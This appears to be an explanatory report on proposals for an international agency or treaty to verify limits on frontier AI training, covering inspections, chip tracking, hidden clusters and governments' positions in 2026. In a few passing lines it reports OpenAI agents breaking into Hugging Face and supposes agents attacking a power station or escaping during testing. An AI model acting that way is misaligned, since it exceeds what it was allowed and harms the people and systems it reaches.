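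The best outcome under any of these plans would be for China to adopt the standard and enforce it against its own companies. But even after China had joined, passed the required law and received its certificate, a Chinese company could still release a dangerous model. The regulator might have missed the danger or knowingly let the company go ahead, and other members could not tell which from reading Chinese law. They would need the test results and training records, and perhaps permission to send people to examine them.

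## How would a treaty agency with inspectors work?

Countries that joined a treaty agency would sign a binding agreement to let its inspectors into data centres, show them records and stop anyone in the country from training models beyond an agreed limit. Most designs borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites since the late 1950s.

### How nuclear inspections work

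The IAEA was set up in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that nobody used its help for military purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

Inspectors work much like auditors. A plant's operator declares what it holds, and they check the declaration by counting, weighing and measuring. Then they balance the account:

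material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and has 512 kg left. Eight kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the IAEA assumes is enough to make a bomb. But a 1% error in measuring 500 kg is 5 kg, so the gap may be a measurement error. The IAEA therefore also seals containers and films them between visits. It monitors more than 700 facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

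If IAEA inspectors find a breach, the agency's head reports it to a board of 35 governments. The board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help.

It also cannot force its way into a site. In the early 1990s, it asked North Korea for a special inspection after receiving intelligence that the country had made undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, later left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, don't have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors.

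### Chips in place of uranium

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would check companies and data centres, whereas Trager's standards body would mostly assess governments. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support the agency, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the IAEA. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a country that failed to meet the agency's standards.

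| Nuclear | AI | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | The same chip can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions |
| Enriching uranium | Training a model | Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed |
| Weapons-grade material | The trained model | Anyone who has the model can copy it |
| Balancing the material account | Comparing declared work with what the chips could have done | A count of chips doesn't show what they computed |

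Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Belfield points out that between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them would soon fall behind.

One of the three main objections to the comparison is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield replies that the leading governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests will show how serious it is. Tests have since produced plenty of evidence, especially on cyberattacks, but governments still haven't agreed on a threshold.

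Critics also object that inspectors cannot weigh or seal AI because it is software. Belfield answers that this is true of a finished model but not of the process that makes it. He calculates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. This is a good reason to inspect training, but inspections would not help an agency recover a model after someone has published or stolen it. Belfield also concedes that his plans would make much less sense if developers could do without huge data centres.

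The last objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield responds that, according to most assessments, it has had real success in building agreement on safeguards and catching violations. Whether a similar record would be good enough for AI depends on how many failures the world could survive. Four countries have nuclear weapons despite the treaty, but nobody has used one in war since the treaty was signed. Scher and colleagues think that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case an AI agency would need a better record than the IAEA's.

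The IAEA also had time to grow. Its model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding. Belfield expects an AI agency to develop gradually too, probably starting with American allies and without China. Such an agency could reassure its members about each other, but not about China, the country they worry about most.

### A treaty with conditions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing proposals and sets out a "conditional" treaty that would allow developers to train very large models if they could satisfy government testers. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it as methods improved. They could also add measures other than compute. The treaty does not yet specify a threshold. Among the proposals reviewed, the lowest was 10^21 FLOP and the highest starting point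 for regulation was 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

A developer that wanted to exceed the threshold would have to give an institute or another public body access to the model, including at least some of its inner workings, at set intervals during training. The institute could demand a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a given level. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure development paused.

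This would give the British and American institutes the power they now lack, since a government that ignored their verdict would break a treaty. Much would also depend on their tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are not yet reliable or comprehensive. A safety case helps by making the developer prove its system is safe, but the institute still has to judge whether the proof is good enough.

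The treaty would have to include the United States and China. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so other institutes would need to accept its results. In practice, a Chinese body would clear Chinese models and an American one would clear American models. Even the British and American institutes, which trust each other, got different results on hacking tests of the same models in 2024. International inspectors could confirm how many chips a Chinese data centre had, but that wouldn't show whether the Chinese testers had been honest or thorough.

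### A treaty with a ban

Scher and colleagues don't think testing can make superintelligence safe enough to build. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their draft treaty would stop development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose technical staff would coordinate inspections.

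| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing at the site, after the developer has shown its code and data |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

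The technical staff could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. People could keep using existing models, which is one reason the draft doesn't abolish AI chips.

The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. If the chips ran at half their top speed in a low-precision format, someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could secretly do a small run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but a banned run of 10^24 FLOP would take about two years.

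Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The operator of a big commercial data centre might only have to admit inspectors, while the owner of a few dozen chips might have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely.

The treaty would also restrict research, because a cap on computing doesn't stop people from finding better ways to use it. Governments would control or ban work on more powerful general-purpose training methods, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.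 Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

If a member suspected a secret project, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and the council's initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other would most want to look. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence agencies and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

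Penalties for countries that broke the rules would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had not signed. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. But carrying it out against a nuclear power would be dangerous, and the countries most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons.

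Scher and colleagues admit that there was no political will for this treaty in 2025. Their draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough for their use to be a major danger. They warned that once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control how people ran it. A year later, OpenAI's Astra was finding and exploiting new flaws in well-protected software. A treaty signed now would need to cover some uses of existing models, which makes it harder to write, because it is much harder to tell what a model is being used for than whether someone is training a new one.

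### One shared laboratory

Other plans would move the most dangerous work into an international laboratory. Companies could then stop racing each other, and governments would have one site to guard instead of several. Scholefield and colleagues describe three versions:

| Plan | Work reserved for the laboratory | What nobody could do |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in Miotti and Wasil's version | Models above 10^24 FLOP | No higher limit given |
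| Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Models above 10^23 FLOP | Train above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Framework convention of Cass-Beggs and others | Models above a "tolerable" level of risk | Build models with "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at all mental tasks. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad aims and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN climate convention does.

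A shared laboratory could attract talented researchers and give countries without frontier companies a reason to sign. However, its members would have to agree on who controlled the models and who could use them. Being an international project would also do little to reduce the harm if the laboratory lost control of a model. Scholefield and colleagues chose not to exempt such a laboratory from their treaty, so it would face the same audits as a company.

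Belfield proposes a narrower project run by the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would be easier to agree on than a worldwide laboratory, but China would have an obvious reason to build its own.

### Registering the chips

Under any treaty, governments would need to know who has the chips. Tracking new chips is the part of verification closest to ready. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Belfield thinks a basic register could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates chip registers as feasible in the near term.

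The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has linked only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

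A register also has to stay accurate after a chip is sold. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server at a known location and time the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which shows that the right chip responded. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km from the server. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have been busy.

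According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could add this check to advanced chips with a software update. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that many older chips lack the firmware for it, so the system won't be able to locate them for as long as they are in use. Owners might also block the update or the questions. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore recommends that new chips stop working unless they can prove where they are.

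### Finding hidden clusters

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A 10,000-chip site needs large cooling units that are unusual for a building of its size. A 1,000-chip site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

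The table compares this with the time a hidden cluster would theoretically need to reach the 10^24 cap, assuming the same chip speed as Scher and colleagues. At the slower speed assumed earlier for Trager's licensing plan, each run would take two and a half times as long.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance of finding them from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Good, unless a state works hard to hide them |
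| 10,000 | 28 hours | Fairly good, but much worse if hidden |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Poor |
| 100 | 4 months | Very poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Almost none |

A cluster far too small for satellites to spot could therefore break the ban in under two weeks. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But a government could hide a larger site underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a military nuclear reactor might supply without the public grid.

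Developers can also split a training run among many small sites, or add old unregistered chips to a registered cluster. Satellites are of little use for detecting either tactic, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip could still expose them. These methods don't need new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. Human sources are less useful at small sites, though, because fewer people know the secret.

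Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first as dangerous models need less computing power. The eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden chips. That is understandable, since engineers can design equipment for buildings they are allowed to enter.

### Confirming what a data centre computed

Inspectors at a declared site could start by accounting for chip time as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Suppose the site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 300,000 chip-days over 30 days. The operator declares 200,000 chip-days of answering customers' questions and shows that the chips stood idle for another 40,000. The 60,000 chip-days left unaccounted for would be enough for five training runs at the 10^24 cap.

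An operator might also misreport what its chips were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. They could also measure power use and traffic between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than using it to answer questions, so an operator could fit slower cables to make large training runs impractical.

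A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would have inspectors record a timed hash of all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the code. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs matched the recorded traffic. Inspectors would still need to watch the doors, because someone could carry data in on a disk.

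The most convenient solution would be a tamper-proof meter inside each chip to count its operations. H100s already have counters that engineers could adapt, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that there are no working prototypes of secure meters for this purpose. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to make new chips or refit old ones. Less secure versions might take months.

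Until then, an agency would need inspectors and cameras in data centres. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off, which is fairly easy to verify. This makes a strict treaty possible with existing technology, but businesses would lose the use of any data centre whose activity the inspectors could not identify.

### Protecting secrets

An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to build a better model. Fears of revealing secrets have stopped inspections before. The Soviet Union resisted on-site checks for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

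Hashes let inspectors keep a record of the traffic without reading it. When they have to see the code or data itself, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors read it at the site and take no copies. More sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But each side would have to trust that the other's monitoring device wasn't also spying on them, so both would want to examine its design and perhaps build it together.

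The monitoring could also harm people who have nothing to do with secret AI projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse verification tools. A register of AI researchers' jobs and interviews would be useful to a government that wanted to control its critics.

### Better methods under a fixed cap

If training efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the agency would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than a single H100 after three. By then inspectors would have to monitor ordinary offices and perhaps homes, which Scher and colleagues consider morally unacceptable.

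Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. An agency that reviewed its threshold once a year could miss such a change.

This is the best argument for their limits on research, though many scientists would hate those limits. The conditional treaty has none, so the institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold and auditing more models. A research ban would probably slow large companies, which need many staff and a lot of computing to test ideas. It would work less well against a few people who had a clever method or used existing AI models to do the research. Neither treaty could rely on a fixed cap for long, and the research ban would gain time only if governments could enforce it.

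### Military data centres

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would have the strongest reasons to refuse inspections and some of the best places to hide a project. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty should ideally cover military models. Scher and colleagues would cover them too, but would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites. If those inspections were too weak, a government could move its banned training to those sites.

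Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would have to accept limits on their own armed forces. Nuclear treaties offer little precedent for this, because the countries with the most nuclear weapons are exempt from full inspection. The two countries might start with meters that show only how much computing a military site does, which would be enough to reveal whether a large training run was possible. But they would need to trust the meters, which are among the least developed inspection tools.

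### Leaving the treaty

A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them. A government leaving to build a banned model would have little reason to cooperate. With a million H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap, in about 12 days.

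Members could make a sudden exit from the treaty harder by fitting chips with switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. They could also use chips that stop working without regular approval from several governments, or keep the largest data centres in other countries. But each option would give a rival or a hacker a way to disable hospitals and businesses that relied on AI.

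Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the most warning, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They hope monitoring and the threat of force will be enough, but with the chips and factories still in place, the other members might have less than two weeks to decide whether to attack.

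## Which governments and companies would support an agency?

At least 21 countries have asked members of the United Nations to look into creating an international institution for frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China was among them when the request came out. The United States rejects any global regulator, while China would accept oversight through the UN. The heads of the leading Western AI companies want common international standards, and some would accept a body, preferably American, that could block a release.

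### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. Under its proposals, companies would have to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The call also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

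Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the Call's text is much weaker than that comparison suggests. The signatories want to "explore" the idea, and they don't say what governments would do once the institution had convened them. The Call is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also doesn't propose a slowdown, although Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for one earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

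At launch the Call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other leaders can still sign.

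Most of the signatories have little direct power over frontier developers, which are mainly American and Chinese. The Netherlands and Germany could give an agency some leverage by withholding chipmaking equipment, but the Call doesn't mention this.

### The American case against a global regulator

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that he would not "stifle growth" of AI and that his government would watch it through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued this position more fully to the Security Council on 23 September.

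Much of the American opposition to an agency rests on competition with China. "We're leading now over China by a lot," Trump said in his speech, and he intends to keep it that way. If an international agency limited training, American companies would probably have to obey, because employees, journalists and courts could expose them. A secret Chinese project might not, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would be hard to find by satellite. The United States could then lose its lead without making anyone safer. This is a good argument against a cap that nobody can verify, but a poor one against sharing incident reports or agreeing on test methods, which would reduce American companies' lead very little.

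Kratsios also objected to giving a central body so much power. He said, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and told other countries to do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. An agency that could block models would control access to a valuable technology, and voters could not remove its leaders. Member governments might use it to learn companies' secrets, hold back a competitor or demand censorship.

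People who want international rules share some of this concern. Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that concentration of power was one of three major threats from AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But rejecting an agency doesn't spread power out. In June 2026, a few American officials caused Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and other countries had no say.

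Finally, the administration thinks that national institutions, existing laws and responsible companies can manage the risks. Kratsios pointed to the government's testing of new models with frontier companies and to clearinghouses that coordinate fixes for security flaws. Voluntary arrangements can change in weeks, while a treaty takes years, and companies know their own models best. But companies can ignore a voluntary arrangement when it becomes expensive, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while such arrangements were in place.

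The Trump administration has softened its position somewhat since those speeches. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, accepting that its voluntary steps might one day become law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined an international meeting on AI safety in November, though the United States did not sign the resulting declaration. These steps are compatible with the position of Kratsios, who supports international dialogue as long as it doesn't "drift towards global governance". The administration might therefore accept a shared channel for reporting incidents well before it accepted inspections.

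### China's case and its own organisation

At the Security Council meeting, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". He said AI was a shared asset and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He warned that rival technology blocs would end up with incompatible standards, which would endanger everyone's security.

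Fu wanted stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The UN suits China better than an American-led group would, because it has a Security Council veto and many developing countries in the General Assembly share its complaint about unequal access.

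Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, and many Chinese companies release their models this way. Those companies would struggle to comply with a red line that allowed a dangerous capability only behind safeguards. China might support a UN body that helped countries obtain AI but oppose one that restricted the release of open-weight models.

China launched its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026, a year after proposing it. It may attract developing countries if it offers them models, training and a say in the rules. But American companies are unlikely to let a Chinese-led organisation test their unreleased models, and Chinese companies would be wary of an American-led one. If each side certified its own developers, buyers would have no assurance that the two certificates meant the same thing.

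### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have done more together on AI safety than their speeches at the UN suggest. Senior officials pledged on 20 September to hold more talks on the subject. Before the presidents met, the two countries had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The United States then announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

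The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in China's account AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

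An incident channel could be very useful in an emergency. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power station in the other, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither meeting is known to have produced a limit on training, a common test or a right to inspect. "Human control" is also vague, because it could mean that a person approves every action or only that a person switches the system on.

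### The Paris Call

France did not sign the Call for Control at launch, but it convened the Security Council meeting two days later. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with atomic energy and said the international community "must now regulate" AI, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought around 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers together in Paris and by video. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

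The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Five had already signed the Call for Control, so France was the only new government. The bigger change was that ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could much more easily compare the British institute's results with another country's.

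Developers also promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and set up ways to shut the models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments plan to create secure channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. They will also study a mechanism for international cooperation on serious incidents, which is the closest the declaration comes to proposing a new body.

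The official copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on inspection. The copy on the French presidency's Élysée site includes "verification" in a list of areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy has the same list without that word.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. The declaration contains no shared risk limits, and the French Center for AI Safety complained that it lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties either, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. The shutdown promise is awkward for Mistral and Hugging Face because their business involves open-weight models, which they cannot recall.

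### Britain's position

Britain voices support for international rules but has been slow to sign agreements. In February 2025 it declined to sign the statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" (Olson, *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*). The United States also declined, after Vice President JD Vance complained about excessive regulation. China, India, Japan and Brazil signed, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

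| Country | Paris statement, February 2025 | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Call, official list of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Japan, India, Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada, Finland, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain's record on these three texts is the same as that of the United States, but its ministers disagree with Washington about what should happen next. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the company heads were right to say preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He wants a single set of global standards and promised that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined Macron's meeting remotely and offered the British institute's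 expertise.

Britain's complaint about the 2025 statement would also apply to the two newer texts, since neither contains a threshold. Britain may also be cautious because it depends on American models. The Call for Control appeared three days before Politico reported that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Signing an appeal for international oversight that week could have made access to those models even harder to recover.

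Burnham has offered to act as an "honest broker" on AI. He may be better placed to approach Washington because he has not joined other countries in signing a text that it opposes. Britain also has a respected testing institute that could draft technical proposals. But China may doubt the neutrality of a close American ally, especially one whose testers need permission from American companies to do their work.

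The G20 is a promising place to try, because the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil all belong to it. But only five of its 19 member countries signed the Call for Control at launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The G20 also works by consensus, so Burnham may have to choose between a vague compact that Trump can accept and a stricter one among willing members.

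Britain has been working with Norway, one of the Call's founders. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers signed on 12 November, provides for the British institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, to share best practice on testing. The two governments will also look for ways their international initiatives can reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations.

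### Canada, the EU and the middle powers

Canada is one of the most consistent supporters of cooperation. It signed all three texts, and its AI minister has suggested an international board to regulate testing and release. Its own initiative is a meeting of like-minded ministers, who could agree on a first draft more easily than the UN's 193 members could.

Canada's domestic record makes some experts sceptical. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, does not object to anything in the Paris Call but thinks it will fail without regulators to follow it up. "The prime minister doesn't seem to like actual regulators," he told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The government has also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that signed the same declaration. The investment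 would give the government a financial interest in a company that an international body might need to restrain.

The European Commission seems to have two positions. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Call for Control in September, but in October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. These positions are compatible if the Commission thinks its law protects Europeans from models sold in Europe and wants other countries to adopt something similar. But the Act would do little about an agent that escaped during testing in California, before its developer had offered the model to anyone in Europe.

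Some critics would rather enforce existing law than negotiate a new agreement. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global treaty would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. The EU and the United States could already use European legislation and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Spielkamp thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. Such threats could well have more effect on OpenAI than another declaration, though they would have less effect on a developer with no staff, sales or property in the EU or the United States.

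LaForge and Orr's middle-power plan would instead make companies pass tests and audits before they could sell in the members' combined markets. They hope India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would join, but none of the four signed the Call for Control at launch, and only eight of the EU's 27 members did. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has nevertheless told the General Assembly that he supports regulating AI. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, is more cautious. She favours exchanges on risk assessment but stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

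Even a large group of countries would have trouble stopping a release elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the group's markets, and testing there takes a month. If the company launches immediately in the United States and a month later in the group's countries, it gives up at most about $0.8 billion in sales. That is probably cheaper than abandoning the market, so it has good reason to take the test. But by then Americans will have been using the model for a month, and any agent it powers can reach computers in Seoul or São Paulo. To prevent this, the group would have to require testing before release anywhere in the world, which the US government would almost certainly resist.

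The United States could also retaliate. It has already shown that it can cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and most of these countries depend on American chips and cloud services. The plan would work best if the group included countries the United States depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for chipmaking.

### What the UN already has

The UN has a scientific panel and a forum for governments, but neither can make binding rules. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and Bengio is one of its co-chairs. The panel published its first report in the summer of 2026 and a shorter thematic brief on 21 September, the day of the Call for Control. Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for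 Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The British and American institutes could therefore supply evidence to the UN without a new agreement.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 UN members together in Geneva for its first session. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) groups it with other summer meetings, including the G7 in Évian, where AI executives sat with heads of government, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The Dialogue is the most inclusive of these meetings, and small countries have few other chances to question the governments that host frontier developers. But with 193 members, it would be slow to write a technical threshold.

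The Security Council has discussed AI repeatedly since 2023 and can impose binding measures, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto them. The council's members disagree about whether global rules are desirable, so it is unlikely to impose any soon.

Several upcoming events could change this. G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has promised to publish details of new standards for discussion before then. Guterres, who endorsed the idea of a new institution and called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, leaves office at the end of the year, and his successor may give the idea a lower priority. The Global Dialogue holds its second session in New York in 2027, some months before November, when Burnham hopes to conclude his compact.

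### What the companies asked for

Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue all spoke to the Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that "if AI is to be democratic, the most important decisions cannot be ..." by laboratories in San Francisco alone. He argued that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share new vulnerabilities.

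Amodei's proposals were closer to a red line. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would need to be able to assess frontier models and verify what they can do. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

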